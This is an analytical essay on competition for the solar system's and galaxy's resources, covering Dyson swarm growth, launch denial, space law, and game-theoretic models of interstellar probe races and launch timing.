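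Small size is better protection, because one square kilometre of panels would look much like an asteroid a kilometre across, and the main belt has roughly a million of those. That protection disappears as the swarm grows. After 20 doublings, or about 13 years at eight months each, the collectors would cover a million square kilometres, more than the disc of Ceres, the largest asteroid. The swarm would then need another 17 years to reach a thousandth of its full size, which would give rivals plenty of time to interfere with it. They would have no realistic chance of matching it, since a rival that started with one square kilometre at the beginning of those 17 years would be a million times smaller. If the swarm doubled every month, the 17 years would shrink to about two.

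An actor would also have to launch its equipment from Earth, and outsiders watch launches closely. McDowell's analysis lists 32,214 catalogued objects in Earth orbit or beyond. Replying to Stone, a commenter argued that developing the technology quickly would take a coordinated research effort larger than the Apollo programme, which is "the opposite of discreet". This is a strong objection to a secret programme staffed by humans, but a weaker one if AI systems do most of the research inside a few data centres, though someone would still have to build and test the machines.

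Neither telescopes nor the size of the programme would reveal its purpose. In a story Stone tells to illustrate the danger, an asteroid-mining company openly builds its mines, starts making solar panels to power them, and ends up with a five-year lead that no one can close. With a doubling time of eight months, a five-year lead is about 180 to 1. Each of the company's steps is one that other mining companies might also take. The clearest warning sign of a ramp-up would be an actor turning most of its output into more collectors and factories, since an ordinary mining company sells most of what it produces.

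The 20% figure seems about right for concealing the purpose of such a programme but too high for concealing its existence. Rivals would probably know about the mines within months, but the danger is that they would then spend years arguing about whether the mines mattered.

### What a rival could do

A rival that cannot match the leader can still try to damage what it has built. In November 2023, Chinese and Russian defence researchers met in Guangzhou to discuss how to jam, hack or destroy Starlink. *Two futures on the Moon*, an opinion piece published in The Space Review in summer 2026, describes documents from the meetings obtained by three European news outlets. One Chinese presentation called the satellites a "space blockade". The piece interprets the plan as an admission that the two countries cannot build an equivalent network and so intend to break the American one. That reading may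 be too simple, since armies also plan attacks on things they could build themselves. Still, the meetings show that two major powers have considered using force against a private company's lead in space, years before that lead threatened to become permanent.

Attacks of this kind would be most useful early on, when the leader still depends on launch sites, control centres and replacement parts on Earth, all of which a rival can reach. Once industry near the Sun or in the asteroid belt can maintain itself, an attacker has to cross millions of kilometres to hit many small, scattered targets that can replace their losses.

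The leader's people and government would remain on Earth even then, and a nuclear-armed rival could threaten them regardless of what happens in space. That may be the main reason to doubt that a lead in space would go uncontested. But the threat has to be credible, and few governments would risk nuclear war over an asteroid mine that might never amount to anything. By the time the danger was obvious, the leader might have the energy and technology to defend itself. A rival would do best to make its demands when the leader's plans are clear but its industry still depends on Earth. That period could last years if the industry doubles every eight months, but only weeks or months if it doubles every month.

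### Whether a leader could close the way to space

The leader might also try to stop its rivals from following it into space. In *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), a rough research note from Forethought, Fin Moorhouse asks whether orbital debris could block access to space, either by accident or because an actor spread it on purpose after launching its own equipment.

Moorhouse estimates the expected number of fatal collisions per launch by multiplying the density of dangerous debris by the rocket's cross-section, its speed and the time it spends in the debris. At present, this gives about one collision in two million launches. The risk is low because a departing rocket crosses the crowded region in about eight minutes, while a satellite stays there for years.

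An industrial explosion would put far more objects into orbit, and collisions between them could set off a chain reaction known as Kessler syndrome. Moorhouse thinks this is more likely than not within ten years of such an explosion if operators keep ignoring traffic and disposal rules and methods for avoiding or removing debris don't improve much. Many satellites would then become very expensive to operate, but the cost of leaving Earth would rise much less. Even if debris made a launch 500,000 times as dangerous as it is now, which is Moorhouse's deliberately pessimistic assumption, about 78% of rockets would get through, and each successful launch would cost about 28% more.

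Moorhouse is somewhat more worried about deliberate debris, which on worst-case assumptions could prevent launches altogether. But he expects that shielding would make this very difficult. The preparations would be hard to hide, and other countries would resist. They could also launch their own craft before debris blocked launches, and those craft would only need to delay the leader, which is much easier than founding an industry. An actor strong enough to survive the reaction could probably have dominated Earth directly, so it is unclear what it would gain from debris.

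Debris therefore looks like a much less promising way to shut rivals out than it might first appear. Moorhouse has limited confidence in these methods and conclusions, and adds that other ways of denying launches might work much better. Armed forces already study how to stop missiles shortly after launch, and a rocket bound for another planet takes off in much the same way. So although the result is good evidence about debris, it is weak evidence that access to space would stay open.

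Debris could also destroy the satellites that governments use to check compliance with arms control agreements and to detect missile launches. Moorhouse expects the loss of those satellites to be destabilising, because it could make striking first more attractive. Losing them would also make it harder to see what a leader was preparing on the ground.

### What the law forbids and permits

The main legal obstacle to claiming the cosmic commons is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which China, Russia and the United States have joined. It forbids states to appropriate outer space by claiming sovereignty, "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means". It also bans nuclear weapons in orbit and military bases on celestial bodies. States must authorise and supervise what their companies do in space, so being private does not exempt a company from the treaty. Every state is still free to explore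 and use space under the treaty.

The Outer Space Treaty doesn't settle whether a miner may own what it digs up. A 2015 US law lets American companies keep and sell the resources they extract. The Artemis Accords, a set of principles for space exploration that the United States launched with seven other countries in 2020, likewise hold that extraction is not in itself appropriation. Signatories promise to act peacefully and openly, limit debris and avoid harmfully interfering with each other. They may also announce temporary safety zones around their operations, which could favour whoever reaches a good site first. The Accords had 70 signatories by July 2026, but they are not a treaty, and China and Russia have not signed.

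Stone concludes that seizing power by building a Dyson swarm is completely legal today, because every step has a precedent. NASA's Parker Solar Probe collects sunlight near the Sun, and Japan and the United States have kept the asteroid samples their spacecraft brought home, with little objection. These are weak precedents for something as large as a swarm, since the two asteroid missions together returned less than 130 grams. A swarm that captured most of the Sun's light would leave little for anyone else, and a rival could reasonably call that appropriation by use. But the law sets no threshold for when use becomes appropriation, so the rival would have to argue that the millionth collector was illegal when the first was not.

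Enforcement is also weak. The treaty has no body that can stop a violation, and any member can leave with one year's notice. An actor that doubled in size every month, starting the day it gave notice, would be 4,096 times its original size when it left. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that a clear breach would prompt other countries to intervene, but under present law an actor could avoid a clear breach by advancing in small commercial steps.

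### Where the contest would be decided

Stone thinks that, of the three stages of competition, the contest on Earth determines about 70% of the long-term future, the contest for the Sun about 30%, and the contest between the stars almost none.

The last figure is so low partly because he expects the winner in the solar system to be able to stop others from leaving. Even a partial Dyson swarm would provide enough energy to do this, and an actor that headed for another star without a swarm would travel slowly and be easy to disrupt. He also doubts that any single actor could take the whole galaxy once several had energy on the scale of a Dyson swarm.

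This second reason supports a narrower conclusion than the numbers suggest. It makes a single winner among the stars unlikely, but it doesn't make an interstellar contest unlikely. Several actors with their own swarms would compete for nearly everything there is to claim, and how they divided it would matter enormously even if nobody won outright. Stone worries at length about such a future, yet the 70% and 30% figures leave almost no room for it.

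The present gaps between rivals also suggest that the contest would be decided in the later stages. If industry takes eight months or longer to double, a follower with today's delays would still get between a quarter and nearly half of the Sun's energy, so the leader would not clearly have won. Faster growth makes it more likely that the contest would be decided early, as does the accelerating growth on Earth that Davidson describes.

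Even a follower far behind the leader might have enough energy for an interstellar launch. In the case with monthly doublings and a seven-month delay, the follower ends up with 0.8% of the Sun's output. Armstrong and Sandberg's launch to every reachable galaxy takes six hours of the Sun's full output, so the follower could power one in about 32 days. With a 14-month delay, it would need about 11 years. A leader that wants the stars to itself therefore cannot rely on having more energy, and has to prevent its rivals from launching for as long as they have any industry in space.

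The weakest point in Stone's estimate is whether the leader in the solar system could stop its rivals from launching. A leader with a hundred times the energy of everyone else could probably watch and threaten any large installation in the solar system. But stopping every small launch is harder, and rivals with nuclear weapons on Earth might make the attempt too dangerous. Suppose that 30% of futures leave the contest on Earth undecided, as Stone estimates, and that in a third of these the leader cannot or will not stop its rivals from launching. Then the contest would reach the stars in a tenth of all futures. The one-third is only a guess, but it would have to be less than one in thirty to bring the probability of an interstellar contest below 1%.

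## Racing from the same starting point

If two actors launch from the same solar system at the same time, neither is nearer to any target, so the one with faster probes gets there first. In a 2018 report, Sandberg calculates how fast each could go with its resources. In his model, the richer actor can claim every target if it finds out where its rival is aiming. A rival that keeps its plans secret can expect a modest share, and possibly a larger one if both actors reach the same physical speed limit.

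### Turning resources into speed

The model involves two groups from one species that have reached technological maturity, which Sandberg takes to mean they can do, and automate, anything that happens in nature. They can convert mass entirely into energy and aim accurately at distant targets. The model assumes that nothing travels faster than light, since faster travel would allow time travel and make it unclear what arriving "as early as possible" meant. It also assumes that whoever reaches a target first keeps it. This last assumption is open to doubt, but it lets the race be analyzed separately from any fighting that might follow.

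Let an actor's resources have mass R. It makes a fraction f of them into probes and converts the rest into energy, which gives it (1 − f)Rc² for the launch. The probes have a total mass of fR, so accelerating them all to a gamma factor of γ takes (γ − 1)fRc². If the actor uses all of its energy, the two amounts are equal:

(γ − 1)f = 1 − f, so γ = 1/f and v = c√(1 − f²)

An actor that turns half of its resources into probes launches them at γ = 2, or 87% of light speed. If it turns only a tenth into probes, they leave at γ = 10, or 99.5% of light speed. Here γ equals the kilograms of resources the actor uses per kilogram of probe. So if two actors send equally heavy probes to the same star, the one that uses more resources on that star arrives first.

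### Why the richer actor wins

In a hypothetical race, a richer actor has 80 units of resources, a poorer one has 20, and 10 units of probes are enough to cover every target.

| | Richer actor | Poorer actor |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | 80 | 20 |
| Fraction made into probes | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| γ | 8 | 2 |
| Speed | 0.992c | 0.866c |
| Time to the nearest star (4.2 light-years) | 4.23 years | 4.85 years |
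| Time to travel 100,000 light-years | 100,790 years | 115,470 years |

The richer actor reaches the nearest star about 0.6 years sooner and the far side of the galaxy about 14,700 years sooner. In this case, which Sandberg calls trivial, both actors travel the same distance to any target, so distance changes only the size of the lead.

Even with a 51 to 49 split, the richer actor would arrive first everywhere, though by only two and a half days at the nearest star and 170 years across the galaxy. Outside the model, one late launch or failed probe would reverse a lead of two and a half days.

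Perfect conversion of mass into energy is a generous assumption, since fusing deuterium with tritium releases less than 0.4% of the fuel's mass as energy, according to Armstrong and Sandberg. If the two actors could power their launches only with fusion, γ would be 1 + 0.00375(1 − f)/f. The richer actor's probes would travel at about 22% of light speed and its rival's at about 9%, so the richer actor would reach the nearest star 30 years earlier. Under Sandberg's assumption of perfect conversion, both actors' probes travel close to the speed of light, where large differences in energy make only small differences in speed.

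A rival also changes how an actor should divide its energy between near and far targets. Sandberg shows that if an actor has no rivals and wants its last probe to arrive as early as possible, it should time all its probes to arrive together. Each probe's speed is then proportional to its target's distance, so a target at a tenth of the maximum distance gets a probe travelling at a tenth of the top speed. A rival with much less energy could easily beat such a slow probe, so an actor with competitors has to use far more energy to reach nearby stars than one without.

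### Fewer probes, sent faster

The poorer actor can choose to aim at just a fraction s of the targets. It then needs only 10 × s units of probes, and its γ rises to 2/s. The table compares its arrival times with those of a richer actor that spreads its 80 units evenly.

| Share of targets the poorer actor aims at | γ | Arrival at 4.2 light-years | Arrival at 100,000 light-years |
|---|---|---|---|
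| All | 2 | 7 months later | 14,700 years later |
| Half | 4 | 38 days later | 2,500 years later |
| A quarter | 8 | Tie | Tie |
| A fifth | 10 | 4 days sooner | 290 years sooner |
| A tenth | 20 | 10 days sooner | 670 years sooner |

The poorer actor has a quarter of its rival's resources, so it ties if it aims at a quarter of the targets and wins if it aims at fewer.

If a richer actor learns that its rival has put all 20 units into one tenth of the targets, it can put slightly more than 20 there and still have almost 60 left for the other nine tenths, where it faces no competition. Sandberg expects the richer actor would have to give up some of its intended targets, at least at first, but in this example it only loses speed. Its γ at the uncontested targets falls from 8 to 6.7, which adds about 350 years to a journey across the galaxy.

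But the reply works only if the richer actor moves last. If the poorer actor sees the new plan before launching, it can switch to a different tenth, where its γ of 20 beats its rival's 6.7. The richer actor can then reallocate again, and so on. Kovenock and Roberson (2010), in *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields*, explain that such a contest has no stable pair of fixed plans unless the richer side has at least n times the poorer side's resources, where n is the number of targets.

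Sandberg writes in his abstract that the richer group pre-empts the other completely "under conditions of transparency". That condition is too weak if transparency means that each side can see the other's plans, because the richer actor has to see its rival's final plan while it still has time to change its own. He states the condition better in his conclusion, where he writes that the group with the most resources wins "unless it is surprised".

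A surprise launch seems quite possible. An actor can hardly hide a Dyson swarm, but it could hide its list of destinations, which is only data until the launch. A launch as short as Armstrong and Sandberg's six hours leaves a rival little time to react, except at targets so distant that a faster probe could leave later and still overtake the first.

### Hidden plans and the Colonel Blotto game

Sandberg notes that randomised strategies will be important when plans are secret, but he doesn't work them out. Game theorists have studied a contest with the same structure, the Colonel Blotto game, for a century. Two players each divide a fixed budget among several battlefields without seeing the other's allocation, and whoever commits more to a battlefield wins it. In the race, the targets correspond to battlefields, because the actor that spends more on a target gets there first. Neither Sandberg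 nor the Blotto theorists apply the game to interstellar probes, so its results carry over only as far as this comparison holds.

The game has proved hard to solve. Paarporn and Marden (2026), in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, trace it to the French mathematician Émile Borel, who in 1921 solved it for equal budgets and three battlefields. A 1950 memorandum to the US Air Force covered unequal budgets, but only for two battlefields. In 2006, the economist Brian Roberson solved the game for unequal budgets and three or more equally valuable battlefields.

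Roberson's main theorem applies if the number of battlefields, n, is at least three and the weaker side's budget is more than 2/n of the stronger side's. The weaker side then wins, on average, a share of the battlefields equal to half the ratio of the budgets. In the example the ratio is 20 to 80, or one quarter, so the poorer actor can expect 12.5% of the targets if there are more than eight.

The richer actor's best strategy is to choose its spending on each target at random, anywhere between zero and twice the average, while keeping the total within its budget. The poorer actor's chance of winning a target is then proportional to what it spends there, so concentrating its resources gains it nothing. Its best strategy is to skip three quarters of the targets, chosen at random, and to spend on the rest as the richer actor does. It wins about half of those, or an eighth of all targets. Kovenock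 and Roberson call the weaker side's strategy "guerrilla warfare". In the race, this strategy would mean sending probes with γ anywhere up to 16, in no pattern that the richer actor could anticipate.

A small number of targets favours the richer actor. When there are four or fewer, it can match its rival's whole budget at each one, so it wins them all if ties go to the richer side. For five to eight targets, the payoffs in the table follow from a formula that Roberson restates in *Errata* (2010), a note correcting the original paper.

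| Number of equal targets | Poorer actor's expected share |
|---|---|
| 4 or fewer | 0% |
| 5 | 8% |
| 6 | 11% |
| 7 | 12% |
| 8 or more | 12.5% |

Sandberg counts ten billion stars in the Milky Way as targets. With that many targets, the theorem would apply to any rival with more than one five-billionth of the leader's resources.

Real targets differ in value, but this probably matters little. Kovenock and Roberson note that the theorem still holds if there are at least three targets of each value. Paarporn and Marden describe a simpler version, the General Lotto game, in which each side must keep to its budget only on average. The weaker side's share is then half the ratio of its budget to the stronger side's, whatever the targets are worth. This version closely approximates the original game once there are about ten targets.

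The race also has a minimum allocation per target, which the Blotto game lacks, because an actor must commit at least the mass of one probe to send one. In the General Lotto version of the example, this minimum raises the poorer actor's share only slightly, from 12.5% to 12.55%.

All of these results assume that each actor wants as many targets as possible. A richer actor that wants to shut its rival out completely, like the dominant group that sends police probes after dissidents, has to win every target, while its rival needs only one. Paarporn and Marden also solve this case. With four times its rival's budget and n targets, the richer side succeeds with probability 2/n when n is greater than four. That is 2% for 100 targets and one in five billion for the stars of the galaxy.

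In this version, the poorer actor's best plan is to put all its resources into one target chosen at random. With ten billion targets, its single probe would need a Lorentz factor (γ) of 20 billion, which no material object is likely to survive. The richer actor therefore has a much better chance of keeping a rival out than the formula gives, and how much better depends on the maximum speed a probe can reach.

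### What limits a probe's speed

The Blotto result requires only that putting more resources into a probe makes it faster, even slightly. If a limit makes extra speed take far more resources, the actor with more resources still wins, but by a smaller margin. That actor loses its speed advantage if there is a maximum speed that both actors can reach.

Extra resources add little speed once probes are already travelling close to the speed of light. If the richer actor doubled its resources from 80 to 160, its probes' Lorentz factor (γ) would double from 8 to 16, but they would reach the nearest star only nine days earlier.

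Braking is another, because a probe that stops by rocket needs far more fuel the faster it travels. The table gives Armstrong and Sandberg's estimates of the launch mass needed to stop their 30-gram replicator.

| Speed before braking | Antimatter rocket | Fusion rocket | Fission rocket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of c | 0.08 kg | 20 kg | 31 tonnes |
| 80% of c | 0.2 kg | 14 tonnes | 32 million tonnes |
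| 99% of c | 3.2 kg | 1.3 billion tonnes | 2.9 × 10²⁷ kg |

The last figure is more than the mass of Jupiter. With fusion rockets, going from 80% to 99% of light speed multiplies the launch mass by almost 100 million. An actor with four times the resources, whose fusion probes can travel at 80% of light speed, would reach only about 84%, even if it converted mass perfectly into energy for the launch.

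These masses assume that a fixed launcher provides the initial speed. Bailer-Jones (2026), in *The Physics of Interstellar Travel*, notes that a rocket that must accelerate itself as well as brake needs the square of the mass ratio required for braking alone, for example 10,000 instead of 100. A probe could save fuel by braking against charged particles in space with a magnetic or electric sail, but such sails would be tens or hundreds of kilometres across and weigh tonnes, which makes them useless for very light probes. All of this is far beyond present technology. Reaching the nearest star in 50 years would require travelling at 8.5% of light speed, about 1,500 times the speed of Voyager 1.

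Dust comes closer to setting a maximum speed. Sandberg estimates that a probe of mass m can survive hitting a grain of mass d only if γ is below 1 + km/(dc²), where k is the energy needed to break apart a kilogram of the probe. For diamond, k is about 66 megajoules. A bare 30-gram replicator that hit a grain of 2.5 micrograms, which Sandberg considers a plausible hazard, would break up at anything above 13% of light speed. The same formula gives a 15-tonne probe a limit of γ ≈ 4,400. That limit is probably too high, since the impact would concentrate its energy in a cone instead of spreading it through the whole probe. Still, dust is much less dangerous to a probe heavy with braking fuel than to a light one.

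Studies of shorter and slower journeys suggest that ordinary dust is manageable. Hoang, Lazarian and colleagues (2016), in *The Interaction of Relativistic Spacecrafts with the Interstellar Medium*, calculate that at 20% of light speed, dust would wear away about half a millimetre of a spacecraft's surface over roughly the first 15% of the gas on the way to Alpha Centauri. If the wear increased in proportion to distance, the whole trip would remove about three millimetres, and a crossing of the galaxy more than 70 metres. For a craft travelling to the nearest stars at 5–10% of light speed, Bailer-Jones thinks about a centimetre of graphite or quartz would protect against all but the largest grains. No shield would stop those, so a mission would have to send a swarm of craft and accept some losses.

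Sandberg shows that if an actor accepts losing some probes, the number it must send for one to get through grows exponentially with distance. If ten are enough for a certain journey, a journey twice as long takes a hundred and one three times as long takes a thousand. He concludes that the need for extra probes hardly matters up to some distance and becomes impractical to meet soon after it.

Even without dust, gas is a problem because it hits a fast probe as a beam of high-energy protons. At γ = 2 the beam carries 46 kilowatts per square metre, 34 times the intensity of sunlight at Earth. At γ = 8, the richer actor's speed in the example, the beam is about 32 times as intense as at γ = 2. Sandberg calculates that a cube one metre across would reach 1,800 K, roughly the melting point of iron, at γ = 12. A metre-long rod with a front of one square centimetre would not reach that temperature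 until γ = 96.

Radiation damage may set a lower speed limit than heat. Above γ = 1.3, or 64% of light speed, collisions between protons produce particles called pions. Yurtsever and Wilkinson (2015), in *Limits and Signatures of Relativistic Spaceflight*, take this as the threshold for safe travel between the stars. They expect intergalactic space to allow much higher speeds because it contains so little matter. The final obstacle there is radiation left over from the Big Bang, which becomes a serious problem at a γ of about 100 million. Sandberg thinks a thick shield or some way of deflecting the protons could handle modest values of γ. The practical limit inside the galaxy could therefore be anywhere from γ = 1.3 to several tens.

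### When extra probes become lottery tickets

The kind of race the two actors are in depends on the height of this ceiling. In the example, the richer actor can reach γ = 8 at every target. If the ceiling is below 8, the poorer actor can tie with the richer one but never beat it. With a ceiling of γ = 5, the richer actor reaches top speed everywhere and has 30 units to spare, while the poorer one reaches it at 40% of the targets. With a ceiling of γ = 2, both reach it everywhere. If the ceiling is above 8, the richer actor cannot reach it at every target at once, and a rival with a secret plan can win some targets outright. Above 16, the ceiling does not affect the Blotto solution.

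Once both actors have reached top speed, they can improve their chances only by sending more probes. Sandberg compares them to "lottery tickets", since each is another chance to arrive slightly earlier or to survive when the rival's probes don't. He gives the probability of winning as R₁/R₂, the ratio of the two actors' resources. This ratio makes sense as odds but not as a probability, because it is greater than one whenever the first actor is richer. With 20 units of resources against 80, the odds are one to four, so the poorer actor wins one target in five.

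This matches a version of the Blotto game in which each target is awarded by lottery, and a player's chance of winning it equals the player's share of the resources committed to it. *Stochastic asymmetric Blotto games* (Duffy and Matros, 2015) shows that this version has only one stable outcome, for any number of players. Each player spreads its resources across all the targets in proportion to their value, and its expected share of the total value equals its share of the total resources. No player has a reason to hide its plan or choose targets at random. The poorer actor's expected share rises from 12.5% to 20%.

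The lottery treats the order of arrival as pure chance, but a richer actor might consistently arrive slightly earlier, for example through better navigation. The poorer actor would then win a target only if all of its rival's probes failed. The table gives the poorer actor's share of the targets that either actor reaches when it sends one probe to each target and the richer actor sends four.

| Chance that a probe survives the journey | Poorer actor's share if arrival order is random | Poorer actor's share if the richer actor's surviving probes always arrive first |
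|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 0.01% |
| 50% | 20% | 3% |
| 10% | 20% | 16% |
| 1% | 20% | 20% |

A tiny lead in arrival time is nearly decisive on a safe journey but makes almost no difference on a very dangerous one. The poorer actor therefore has a reason to prefer dangerous routes and distant targets. Sandberg expects a similar outcome because the richer actor can spend its surplus on securing safe targets, leaving its rival to gamble on risky ones.

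Inside the galaxy, even a weak follower could probably take part in such a lottery. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, a full Dyson swarm could launch a 15-tonne fusion probe towards each of ten billion stars at 80% of light speed in about 40 hours. A follower with 0.8% as much energy could do the same in about seven months. If the ceiling is near γ = 1.3, both actors could easily reach it, and the leader could use its extra energy only to launch more probes. If the ceiling is higher, the leader could use that energy to launch faster ones.

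In a lottery, a follower held back by today's delays in AI would get the same share of the stars as of the Sun's light. With hidden plans, it would get a smaller share of the stars, as the table shows for two actors that launch together after their ramp-ups.

| Follower's delay | Industry's doubling time | Follower's resources relative to leader's | Follower's share with hidden plans |
|---|---|---|---|
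| 4 months | 8 months | 71% | 35% |
| 7 months | 8 months | 55% | 27% |
| 14 months | 8 months | 30% | 15% |
| 7 months | 1 month | 0.8% | 0.4% |

A leader that could read its rival's final plan and respond in time would reduce these shares to zero. Otherwise, even the follower in the last row could expect about 40 million of the galaxy's ten billion target stars.

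## Launch early, wait, or gather resources first

The shares worked out so far assume that both actors launch at the same moment, but each actor also chooses when to launch. It can launch early at whatever speed it can reach, or wait until it can build faster probes. It can also settle a few nearby stars and use their resources to launch faster probes toward distant ones. An early launch tends to win nearby targets, while a later, faster launch tends to win distant ones. Gathering resources first is a kind of waiting, and it is worthwhile only over longer distances than Sandberg's worked example suggests.

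### When a later probe arrives first

A probe that travels a distance L at speed v₁ arrives after L/v₁. If a rival launches d years later at a higher speed v₂, its probe arrives d + L/v₂ after the first launch. The later probe therefore wins if

L(1/v₁ − 1/v₂) > d

A probe at 50% of light speed takes two years to cover a light-year, and one at 80% takes 1.25 years. The faster probe gains nine months per light-year, so if it launches three years later, it catches up after four light-years.

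An early launcher's worst possible rival moves at almost the speed of light. Setting the rival's speed, v₂, to c therefore gives the distance within which a head start is safe from any pursuer.

| Speed of the early probe | γ | Distance protected by each year of head start |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of c | 1.02 | 0.25 light-years |
| 50% of c | 1.15 | 1 light-year |
| 80% of c | 1.67 | 4 light-years |
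| 87% of c | 2 | 6.5 light-years |
| 99.5% of c | 10 | 200 light-years |
| 99.995% of c | 100 | 20,000 light-years |

At high speeds, a probe with Lorentz factor γ falls behind light by about 1/(2γ²) years per light-year, so each year of head start keeps it ahead of a light-speed pursuer for about 2γ² light-years. Doubling γ quadruples this distance. A real pursuer would be slightly slower than light, so the probe would stay ahead for somewhat longer. At γ = 10, a probe stays ahead of a rival at γ = 20 for 264 light-years per year of head start, compared with 200 against light.

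A slow early launch therefore secures very little of the galaxy. Sandberg uses a local density of 0.004 stars per cubic light-year, which means a ten-year head start at γ = 2 protects about 4,500 of the ten billion stars he counts as targets. In the earlier race between a richer actor at γ = 8 and a poorer one at γ = 2, the poorer actor would need a head start of almost 14,700 years to keep the whole galaxy.

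On trips to other galaxies, tiny gains in speed justify long delays before launch. Sandberg notes that over a billion light-years, a gain of one billionth of the speed of light justifies waiting a year. Going from 99% to 99.1% of light speed would justify waiting about a million years, ignoring the expansion of space.

### How long an actor without rivals should wait

If later probes keep overtaking earlier ones, it may seem that nobody should ever leave. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, calls this the incentive trap and shows that steady growth in speed provides a way out of it. Suppose a journey would take τ₀ years if a probe left today, and the speed of the best available probe doubles every h years. A probe that leaves after t years arrives after a total of

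t + τ₀ · 2^(−t/h)

Waiting another year delays departure by a year but shortens the travel time by a fraction (ln 2)/h, where h is the doubling time in years. The delay equals the time saved when the journey takes h/ln 2 years, or 1.44 doubling times. An actor that wants to arrive as soon as possible should wait while the journey would take longer than that, and then leave.

Kennedy's example is a trip to Barnard's Star, six light-years away. According to the website Centauri Dreams, he starts with a craft that travels at 150 kilometres per second, which would take 12,000 years to arrive, and assumes that speed doubles every century. His result, quoted in Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020), is to leave in about 635 years and travel for 145.

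The answer depends heavily on the doubling time of vehicle speed. Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, estimates it from the fastest vehicles of the past two centuries, from an 1804 steam locomotive at about a metre per second to Voyager 1 at 17 kilometres per second. That is 14 doublings in 211 years, or one every 15 years. With this doubling time, Kennedy's traveller would reach Barnard's Star in about 160 years instead of 780. A trend from locomotives to space probes is a weak basis for predicting starships, and Heller warns that small changes in the growth rate have dramatic effects.

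The best departure date also depends on the target. On Heller's trend, an actor should leave for Alpha Centauri, 4.3 light-years away, once it can reach 20% of light speed. It should leave for Sirius, at 8.6 light-years, 13 years later at 36%, and for 70 Ophiuchi, at 16.6 light-years, 25 years later at 57%. An actor that follows the wait calculation therefore launches to the nearest stars first and to more distant ones later.

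Nobody is close to being able to launch early. Breakthrough Starshot, a privately funded plan to send gram-sized craft past Alpha Centauri at 20% of light speed, aimed to launch around 2040. Its backers paused it in 2024, according to Centauri Dreams' *Starshot Is a Success, Part I* (2026). In Scientific American's *How a Billionaire's Plan to Reach Another Star Fell Apart*, Kelvin Long, a physicist who worked on the project, said a launch was more likely in 30 or 40 years. Starshot's craft would also have no way to stop, so they could not claim anything.

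AI could shorten the wait and raise the best departure speed. If it fitted a century of progress into a decade, as MacAskill and Moorhouse think more likely than not, Heller's doubling time would fall from 15 years to 18 months. On Heller's trend, an actor that could already reach Alpha Centauri in 100 years would arrive soonest by waiting 33 years and leaving at about 20% of light speed, which would get it there 55 years from now. With progress ten times as fast, it would wait about seven years, leave at 82% of light speed and arrive twelve and a half years from now.

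An actor with no rivals would wait much longer before launching probes to distant stars. A probe with Lorentz factor γ reaches a star L light-years away about L/(2γ²) years after light would, so waiting for a faster probe can make the arrival earlier by at most that amount. At γ = 10, this is eight days for Alpha Centauri but 500 years for a star 100,000 light-years away. If the energy available for each probe doubled every eight months, the best time to launch to the farther star would be when probes could reach γ ≈ 320. Gas and dust inside the galaxy would probably destroy a probe at speeds well below that, so a patient actor would wait until it could launch probes at the highest speed they could survive.

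### What rivalry does to the wait

Kennedy thinks the calculation matters most in a race. In a comment on the Centauri Dreams article, he wrote that a group that leaves at the wrong time will "end up last in the race". This is because a probe that leaves on the best departure date arrives before probes that leave earlier or later, as long as everyone has the same technology.

Economists study similar problems as pre-emption games, in which waiting makes a move cheaper but moving first brings a reward. *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) established the standard version, in which two firms decide when to adopt a new technology. The cost of adopting falls over time, but the first firm to adopt earns higher profits until the second follows.

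*Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games* (Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler, 2014) explains how rivalry leads firms to adopt earlier. A firm certain to be first would adopt on the date that best balanced falling costs against the profits lost by waiting. But if it plans to do that, its rival does better by adopting just before, so the firm does better by moving earlier still, and so on. The date stops getting earlier only when going first is so expensive that it earns no more than going second. In the paper's two-firm example, a firm certain to be first would adopt after 11.4 years. Rivalry moves the first adoption to 10.1 years, and the second firm follows at 13. At 11.4 years, being first would have been worth about 6% more than being second, and the earlier date uses up all of that advantage.

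In this game a firm gets its reward when it moves, but in the race for the stars an actor gets a star only when its probe arrives. Launching before the date that gives the earliest arrival means arriving later, so the fear of being beaten cannot by itself push the launch any earlier than that date. It can override every other reason for delay, such as lower costs, more safety checks or a longer debate about whether to go at all. An actor with no rivals might wait centuries for these, while one with a rival has to launch close to that date.

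A small technical lead is decisive in this setting. If a follower's technology improves at the same rate but seven months behind, its earliest possible arrival is also seven months behind the leader's. With Heller's 15-year doubling time, the leader could depart about five years before or after its own best date and still arrive first.

Later movers can also do better than earlier ones. In *Better Late than Early* (Dutta, Lach and Rustichini, 1993), firms can keep improving a product until they release it. In some markets, the firms race to enter first. In others, one firm enters early with a poor product and has a temporary monopoly, while its rival keeps improving its own product and eventually earns more. The race resembles the contest for near stars, which the first arrival keeps, while the second case resembles the contest for distant stars, where an actor that waits overtakes one that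 launched early. However, an actor can send probes to both near and distant stars, whereas each firm in the model moves only once.

Mutual waiting can also be stable. Fudenberg and Tirole find that if the gain from pre-emption is small enough, both firms may adopt late, which leaves both better off than a rush to adopt first. For distant stars, the gain from a slow early launch is close to zero, because a probe launched later overtakes it. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler show that with more than two players, several may move at the same moment if being second is much better than being third but being first is only slightly better than being second. A group of roughly equal actors might therefore wait for years and then launch almost together.

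### Whether rivals would wait for mature technology

Sandberg suggests that rational rivals might all wait until their technology is mature. A richer actor that launches early gives up future improvements in speed, and a patient rival may overtake it. Launching early makes sense only if the improvements still to come are smaller than the richer actor's advantage in resources. If everyone waits, they launch with the same technology and the richer actor wins, provided it can see and respond to its rival's plans.

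The argument is persuasive for distant stars but much weaker for near ones. An actor need not choose a single launch date, because a slow early launch takes little energy. On Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, a small fusion probe that can stop from 50% of light speed weighs about 20 kilograms. Launching it takes 2.8 × 10¹⁷ joules, or about four hours of humanity's present energy use. A hundred square kilometres of solar collectors near Mercury's orbit could supply that in eleven days if a third of the sunlight became usable power, as in their plan for Mercury. So an actor could send probes to the nearest stars early in its ramp-up and still send faster ones to the rest of the galaxy later.

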